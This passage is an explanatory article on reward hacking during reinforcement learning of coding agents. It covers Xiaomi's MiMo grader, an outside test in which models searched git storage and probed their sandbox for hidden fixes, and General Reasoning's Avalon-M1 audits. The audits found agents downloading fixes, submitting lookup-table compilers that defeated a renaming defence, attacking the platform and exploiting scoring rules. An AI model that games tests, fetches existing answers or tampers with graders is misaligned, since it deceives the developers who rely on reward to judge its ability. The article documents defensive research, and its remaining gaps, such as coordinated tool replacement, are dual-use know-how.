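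Pro's score on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during training. Xiaomi doesn't describe any updates to the grader over the same period, so the grader may not have become better at detecting hacks as the model became more capable. It still had the advantage of access to the full log of every attempt, and it could compare several solutions to the same task.

Dong and colleagues trained Flash on coding tasks with and without the grader. After 28 steps, the model scored 62.2% on DeepSWE when trained with the grader and 50.2% when trained without it. Scores in the run without the grader had begun to fall. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly used questionable ways to pass tests, such as hiding errors, relaxing validation and changing settings specifically for the evaluation.

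These results support the grader as a whole, but they don't show how much the zero reward for copied solutions contributed, because the grader also ranked quality and the comparison includes no hack rates for the two runs.

### A confirmed share below 2%

The share of rollouts that Xiaomi logged as confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both Flash and Pro. At about 25,000 rollouts per step, a single step could include up to about 500 confirmed hacks.

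If Xiaomi divided by all rollouts, including those from non-coding tasks, 2% overall would correspond to about 2.9% of the coding rollouts. The share among rewarded rollouts could be higher still, as it was in Maco-RL's early run.

The figure also leaves out hacks that the grader missed or could not confirm. If the grader confirmed half of all hacks, a confirmed share of 2% would mean a true share of 4%. Xiaomi doesn't report checking a random sample of accepted passes to estimate how many hacks were left out.

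The low share is still useful evidence, because a takeover like the one in the LeetCode experiments would probably have raised the confirmed share well above 2%, unless the grader missed almost every instance of that hack. Xiaomi did not run a matching experiment without the hack agent or the cleaned containers, so the figure can't show which safeguard was responsible.

### An outside test with no fix to find

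In November 2026, Gui tested nine released models, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, in a sandbox with no fix to find. He used 20 tasks, ten from the Linux kernel and five each from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. He chose tasks that models solved only some of the time, because he wanted ones hard enough to prompt hacking.

Each model attempted each task three times with the same tools. The models could read the repository and propose a plan but could not edit files. Gui removed all later commits from git's storage and blocked the network.

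He divided suspicious behaviour into three levels. The lowest covers attempts to read later commits through git's normal branches or to contact the original repository. The next covers searches of git's raw storage for commits that no branch leads to. The most serious covers searches of the rest of the container, including installed packages and temporary files, and attempts to probe the sandbox.

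At least one model made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions were easy jobs, correcting an email address in a file header and adding a file type to a list. The table covers the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks and counts a task if the model made an attempt in any of its three runs.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
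| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |

Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 had one case each, both queries about installed packages in a task about a broken build. Gui regards those queries as ordinary engineering. Excluding them would reduce both counts to zero.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash went further on several tasks. While working on an FFmpeg video decoder, it tried to download the fix, tested the limits of its network access, and searched temporary storage and the wider file system. On an LLVM task, it searched git's storage for commits that weren't reachable from any branch and checked the reflog, which records earlier branch positions.

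The sample is too small for a precise rate. If the ten tasks were a random sample, finding attempts in four of them would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. The count combines three runs per task, so the attempts could have occurred in between 4 and 12 of MiMo's 30 runs. The tasks were also unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model would search during everyday work.

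Xiaomi's figure of less than 2% covers solutions that depended on an existing answer, whereas Gui counted MiMo's searches that could not succeed, so the two findings are compatible. If a model searches for a fix, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly, Xiaomi's rule leaves its reward unchanged. Training then reinforces the whole rollout, including the search, unless the quality ranking lowers its weight.

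Gui blames leaky training environments for the searches. In MiMo's case, the hack agent may have missed leaks in some environments, but the behavior could also have started earlier. Xiaomi had seen hacking in early experiments, and after reinforcement learning it trained the released model further to learn from several specialist models. The test conditions may also have mattered, because Xiaomi's training instructions prohibited retrieving existing solutions, while Gui describes no such instruction in his test.

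Gui tested only the released model, so his results cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the searches more common. Running the same tasks on versions of MiMo saved before and after that stage would show this.

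## Auditing rollouts throughout a run: Avalon-M1

Xiaomi searched for exploits mostly before training. General Reasoning, which trained Avalon-M1, also audited its environments beforehand but discovered many kinds of exploit only when its model used them. Its November 2026 paper describes how it found and fixed these exploits during the run.

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and is trained to work in a team of copies. One acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight more, which share its files and a message board. Every token the team writes gets the same advantage, so if one member copies an answer, training reinforces the whole team's work. Training ran for 200 steps, and by the end a team could work on a task for just over five hours. Of the 147 environments, 48 were in software and IT, and the rest covered fields such as finance, science and games. Zarov and colleagues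 built most of them and took others from public releases.

### Four kinds of check

Every one to three days, the developers extracted a record of each session (one attempt in one environment) from the training logs. It listed the tool results, errors, rewards and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

- They tested rules that every session should obey. For example, a session should end only once, and its reward should be a finite number.
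- They measured how often crashes in the environment or the infrastructure cut sessions short.
- They searched commands and outputs for suspicious patterns, such as reading the grader's files, using git to look past the task's commit, or downloading from code-hosting sites.
- They looked for unusual scores. This meant finding large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and examining the three best sessions in each environment. For those three, they rebuilt the submitted program from the log of edits and checked what it actually did.

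They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

The score checks can catch tricks that a pattern search would miss. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact program format that web browsers run. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

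The three highest-scoring sessions in each of 147 environments total 441, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in a round. A hack with an average score could therefore go undetected unless it matched a known pattern or many sessions used it in the same way.

### What needed fixing

The table shows the kinds of reward hacking that the audits found. An environment can appear in more than one row.

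| Problem | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The environment showed the model the answer | Hidden test names in feedback | 60 |
| A trivial answer scored well | Reporting an error every time | 16 |
| The program passed its work to an existing tool | A server "in Rust" that ran a Python server | 15 |
| The model could find the solution | A later fix in git history | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour | More reward for more tool calls | 11 |
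| The program stored answers to public tests | A C compiler with a table of outputs | 2 |

The most common problem was that environments revealed reference answers, grading criteria or test names in their feedback, in the data attached to a tool result, or in error messages meant to help the agent retry. In SWE-rebench V2, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. An agent could use a name such as "test_empty_list_returns_none" (an invented example) to work out what to change before submitting again. The repaired environments return only correctness, scores and counts.

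Many other fixes dealt with reliability. Failures that killed sessions affected 49 environments, and 34 had wrong grading or broken tasks. Another 48 needed an update because they regraded repeated submissions. In 24, agents on the same team interfered with one another by using the same files, counters or graders at once.

Reliability also affects what the model learns. The developers can retry or discard a crashed session, but if an environment wrongly returns a reward of zero, training treats it as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues add that these zeros tend to follow particular behaviours, so they can teach the model to avoid harmless behaviour.

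### Faults in public environments

The developers had trouble with nearly all the environments that they took from other groups.

| Public release | Fault |
|---|---|
| SWE-smith | The bug was an uncommitted change, so the agent could undo it with git |
| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | The full git history included the later fix |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Feedback named the hidden tests |
| MiMo-V2.6 coding tasks | In 519 of 2,698 tasks, the finished code was on the main branch |
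| R2E-Gym | Some tasks had empty problem statements |
| TMax-15K | 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed |

SWE-smith's builders had inserted each bug into working code without committing the change, so `git diff` displayed the bug and `git checkout --` restored the original code.

The MiMo tasks are part of the environments Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6 in October 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a release of about 3,000 software-engineering tasks, which is consistent with the 2,698 that Zarov and colleagues examined. About 19% of the tasks they examined contained the finished code.

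This is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's pre-training search, in which its hack agent eventually found no working exploit in any environment. Looking at another branch is one of the first things such an agent should try. Most likely, the released containers differed from the screened ones, perhaps because Xiaomi packaged them separately. Xiaomi does not say whether the released set went through the same screening. Its clean-up also targeted commits later than the base commit, but some tasks start from a feature that already existed, so their finished code may not have counted as later.

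Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the released tasks, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.1% to 66.2%. If the tasks had the same fault during training, the model could have earned full reward on nearly one in five of them by copying from another branch. The benchmark score doesn't measure whether the model learned to copy this way.

### From git history to GitHub

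Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the task repositories so that agents could not use git's commits, branches, tags or log to reach anything after the task's commit. In one audit after this repair, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions instead downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the other 42.

The total reward from each group was

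24 × 0.58 ≈ 13.9

42 × 0.05 = 2.1

so the downloads accounted for 13.9 / 16.0, or about 87% of all reward, although they made up only 36% of sessions.

Suppose one task has 16 attempts in about the same proportions. The model downloads the fix in six of them, for a reward of 0.58 each, and gets 0.05 in each of the other ten. The mean reward is about 0.25, so the advantage is about +0.33 for each attempt with a download and about −0.20 for each of the others. Training would mostly teach the model to look for the fix online.

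The average reward over all 66 sessions was 0.24, nearly five times the average for the sessions without downloads. Someone who watched only the reward would have greatly overestimated the model's ability at these tasks.

The 66 sessions are a small sample, and the model may have used downloads more often on some tasks than on others. Zarov and colleagues also don't say how many sessions used GitHub before the repair. The audit therefore shows that the model still obtained fixes after the git history was removed, but not how many of the downloads replaced searches of that history. Outside OpenSWE, the pattern also appeared in SWE-rebench V2, where 11 of the 19 sessions with full reward had fetched something over the network.

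### Network rules for each task

The developers disabled network access where possible. Some environments needed it to install packages or download trained models, so the developers wrote an egress policy for each sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox applies an ordered list of rules about the site, the path on that site and the type of request. The task's own rules come first, followed by general permissions for common package registries, and the proxy blocks everything else.

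The proxy examines the request itself, so how the agent writes the command doesn't matter. This avoids one weakness of the Qwen team's blocker, which looked for suspicious words in the text of a tool call. When the proxy blocks a request, it also immediately returns a refusal with a reason, so the agent's tools don't hang.

Setting up a task may require access that the agent should not have, for example to clone a repository. The environment can use one policy during set-up and then switch to a stricter one. It waits until the proxy has closed every connection opened under the first policy before it lets the agent run a command. Otherwise, the agent might be able to keep using one of those connections.

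Like Cursor, the developers had to block package releases that contain the fix. For projects in the Go programming language, a public registry serves later commits as if they were package versions. Forks, which are copies of the project under other owners, may carry the same releases.

| Request | First rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download textutil | Allow Go packages | Allowed |
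| Download a later version of quickparse | Deny quickparse | Blocked |
| Download a known fork of quickparse | Deny known forks | Blocked |
| Open quickparse's GitHub page | Deny everything else | Blocked |
| Download an unlisted copy of quickparse | Allow Go packages | Allowed |

The rules against quickparse must come before the general permission for Go packages, or the later versions would be allowed. The last row shows a remaining gap, because a policy can deny only the copies its writer knows about. Zarov and colleagues don't report how many sessions still obtained a fix with these policies in place.

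### A sandbox the agents can rewrite

The agents on a team share an administrator account inside a sandbox that runs under gVisor, software that separates a container from the host's operating system. They can change file owners, ignore file permissions and switch to other user accounts. This lets them rewrite almost anything in the sandbox, including the compiler, the system libraries, the files to be graded and the program that runs their commands. They can't trace other processes or change the system clock.

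Zarov and colleagues found graders that relied on files the agent could change, including a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could create. They therefore decided to trust nothing inside the sandbox. They now keep reference answers on a separate environment server and add hidden tests to the sandbox only when a submission is ready for grading.

The server also checks whether the agent has replaced any tools or graded inputs. At the start, it lists these files and records each one's change time, which Linux updates automatically. An agent can reset a file's separate modification time to make a new file look old, but it would need control of the clock to fake the change time. The server compares the files with its original list before grading and again before giving credit.

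This check still relies on programs inside the sandbox to list the files, so an agent that replaced several of those programs in a coordinated way could hide its changes. The developers have not seen this happen. They record every command in logs kept outside the sandbox, so a search of the logs should reveal an attempt to overwrite the programs.

The audits found agents attacking the platform itself in 25 environments, including 23 of 146 sessions in a security competition, where such attempts are less surprising. Agents tried to kill or trace the process that ran their commands, and some moved system libraries. These actions ended their own sessions, and Zarov and colleagues found no case where an agent obtained login credentials.

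### Four designs they rejected

The reasons for this arrangement are clearer from the alternatives that the developers considered:

- They could have relied on isolating the submitted program while it ran. Isolation limits what a program can do, but the program may already contain a table of answers or a copy of another tool.
- They could have built and graded submissions on the environment server. This would stop an agent from tampering with the grading tools, but it would run the agent's code next to the reference answers, on a machine that every session shares.
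- They could have tested whether the checking tools had changed. But those tests would use other tools in the same sandbox, and an agent with administrator rights could restore the clean versions just for the test.
- They could have refused to grade whenever isolation failed. An agent could then disable the isolation on purpose and turn every grade into an error, which ends the session without a score. A team that expected a low score could use this to avoid it.

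Zarov and colleagues found flaws in their environment's isolation through tasks that ask agents to build a program from scratch in a particular language. One team of agents, asked to write the database server Redis in Rust, submitted a Rust program that just started a server written in Python. The environment should have isolated the program from tools like Python, but the isolation tool did not work under an administrator account, so the grader had silently run every submission without it. The developers had also missed a copy of Python in the container because it was not in the usual place.

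Repairing the isolation tool would have blocked that route, but an agent could still copy an existing library into its own source code, as one did for a Go text parser. The developers therefore check how a program is made. For Rust, the build rejects `unsafe` code, which could bypass the other checks, and rejects any finished program that can start another. It allows only approved libraries and runs offline with a fixed set of tools. The container build fails if any Python program remains, whatever its file name.

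These checks depend on the language. OCaml has no setting that bans unsafe code, and its build files can run scripts, so the developers had to write a strict parser for build files, ban particular modules and keep some isolation as a backup.

### A compiler with stored answers

In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. The sandbox included the test programs by design, along with gcc, a standard C compiler that the environment needed for the last stages of building a program. An agent could therefore run gcc on each test program, store the results, and submit a "compiler" that looked them up.

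The environment already defended against this by testing each submission on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around the defence by replacing every name with the same placeholder and removing comments and spaces before it looked up a program, so an altered copy still matched the original.

| Version | Line in the program | What the agent looked up |
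|---|---|---|
| Original | `int total = 5;` | `int NAME=5;` |
| First defence | `int x7 = 5;` | `int NAME=5;` |
| Stronger defence | `int total = (0x5);` | `int NAME=(0x5);` |

The first defence changed only details that the agent ignored, so the agent's table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

The developers responded by changing more than names and spacing, for example by writing numbers in another form or adding unnecessary brackets. The table then failed on 98.6% of programs. This works well against this particular table, but an agent could learn to remove the brackets and convert the numbers back before looking up a program. Zarov and colleagues regard new programs for every build as the complete fix, since a table can't contain the answer for a program that didn't exist when the agent made the table.

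This is one of the few repairs in the paper measured before and after. However, the figure comes from testing the old table, so it doesn't show what later agents tried.

### A score that rewarded guessing

In another environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, but 93% of the visible tests for one function expected it to fail. A driver in which that function always failed earned about 80% of the points in each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37.

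A cryptography environment had a scoring rule that seemed to prevent programs from earning reward by accepting every input. Its tests contained valid inputs, which a program should accept, and invalid ones, which it should reject. Within each group of tests, the rule multiplied the success rate on valid inputs by the success rate on invalid ones, so a program that accepted everything scored 1 × 0 = 0.

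A program that guesses at random gets about half of each kind right and earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers simulated such a program and found that it would score about 12,200, while their own partial solution scored 1,500.

One of their replacements for rules like this is *Youden's J*, a measure that Rad and colleagues applied to verifiers. Here, J is the share of valid inputs accepted plus the share of invalid inputs rejected, minus 1.

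| Program | Valid inputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Product | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Usually correct | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Changing the guessing rate doesn't help. A program that accepts a random 70% of inputs will accept about 70% of the valid ones and reject about 30% of the invalid ones, so J is still about zero. Guessing can score above zero by luck on a small set of tests, but it should gain nothing on average unless the environment rounds negative scores up to zero.

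Zarov and colleagues also added automatic tests that run very simple programs through the grader and require each to score about zero. The programs they list always pass, always fail, print nothing or give one fixed answer. None of these would have exposed the problem with random guessing, so the scoring formula still matters.

### "Close the property, not the symptom"

After some exploits returned in another form, Zarov and colleagues concluded that it is better to test for the required property directly than to block individual exploits. Renaming variables dealt with one way of storing answers, but new test programs check whether the compiler can handle a program it has not seen before. Similarly, they can better judge whether an agent wrote a program from scratch by checking how it was built than by blocking one copy of Python.

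The advice is most useful when a computer can check the property. In repository repair, the desired property is that the model worked out the fix itself instead of obtaining the existing one. A clean history and a closed network come close to ensuring this, but the egress policies still depend on a list of projects, forks and registries. Zhang and colleagues found solutions in installed copies and build files, which network rules do not affect.

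An environment also cannot remove what a model remembers from earlier training. In a simulation of betting on past cricket matches, the agents' bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues say this is consistent with the model remembering match results.

### Honest work that the defences blocked

Some of the new checks rejected legitimate programs. The paper groups these cases with ones where the grader or a limit on output length hid results from the agent. The two problems together led to fixes in 23 environments, but the paper does not say how many of those had rejected legitimate programs.

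Such false negatives can reverse what the model learns from a correct attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a check wrongly gives one of them a zero, that attempt's advantage falls from +0.75 to about −0.19.

The developers made several checks less strict. Warnings from checks during a run now go into the session's record without changing the grade. Before a file comparison can block a submission, the server measures again. It does not store the verdict, so an agent can correct the problem and resubmit without the earlier mistake counting against it.

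This protects honest agents but leaves some hacks to be caught in the next audit. If isolation fails and the grader only records a warning, a program that exploits the failure can still be rewarded. The build checks reduce this risk for programs written from scratch, if the checks cover the exploit.

### Limits of auditing one's own run

The audits checked rollouts for hacks after the model had trained on many of them. The last seven training steps contained about 101,000 rollouts. If each rollout was one session, the largest audit rounds covered about seven model updates at that stage. By comparison, Xiaomi's online grader could set a confirmed hack's reward to zero before the model learned from it.

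Avalon-M1's method of choosing environments could have made a delay more harmful. Its sampler favoured environments where the average reward was changing, on the assumption that the model was learning something there. But reward also rises when a model is learning to hack. At the project's settings, the sampler would draw an environment whose reward rose steadily by 0.1 standard deviations per step about 2.7 times as often as one with no trend. Zarov and colleagues don't report whether this happened with any of the exploits.

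The Avalon-M1 developers also don't report the number of audit rounds or how the overall rate of hacking changed during the run. The audits led to 305 merged fixes, but for most of them there is no count of how often the exploit appeared afterwards. The final model's benchmark scores can't show what effect the audits had, because the project had no matching run without them.

General Reasoning also decided what counted as a hack, searched for hacks and judged whether the repairs were good enough. The developers had complete logs and knew their environments well, which helped them find problems that outsiders would have missed. But they could have missed the same flaw when they built an environment and again when they audited it.

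Outsiders can check the faults in public releases by downloading the same versions and, for example, looking for finished code on the main branch of the MiMo tasks. The repaired environments are harder to examine, because when General Reasoning published the paper, it had only announced plans to release them.
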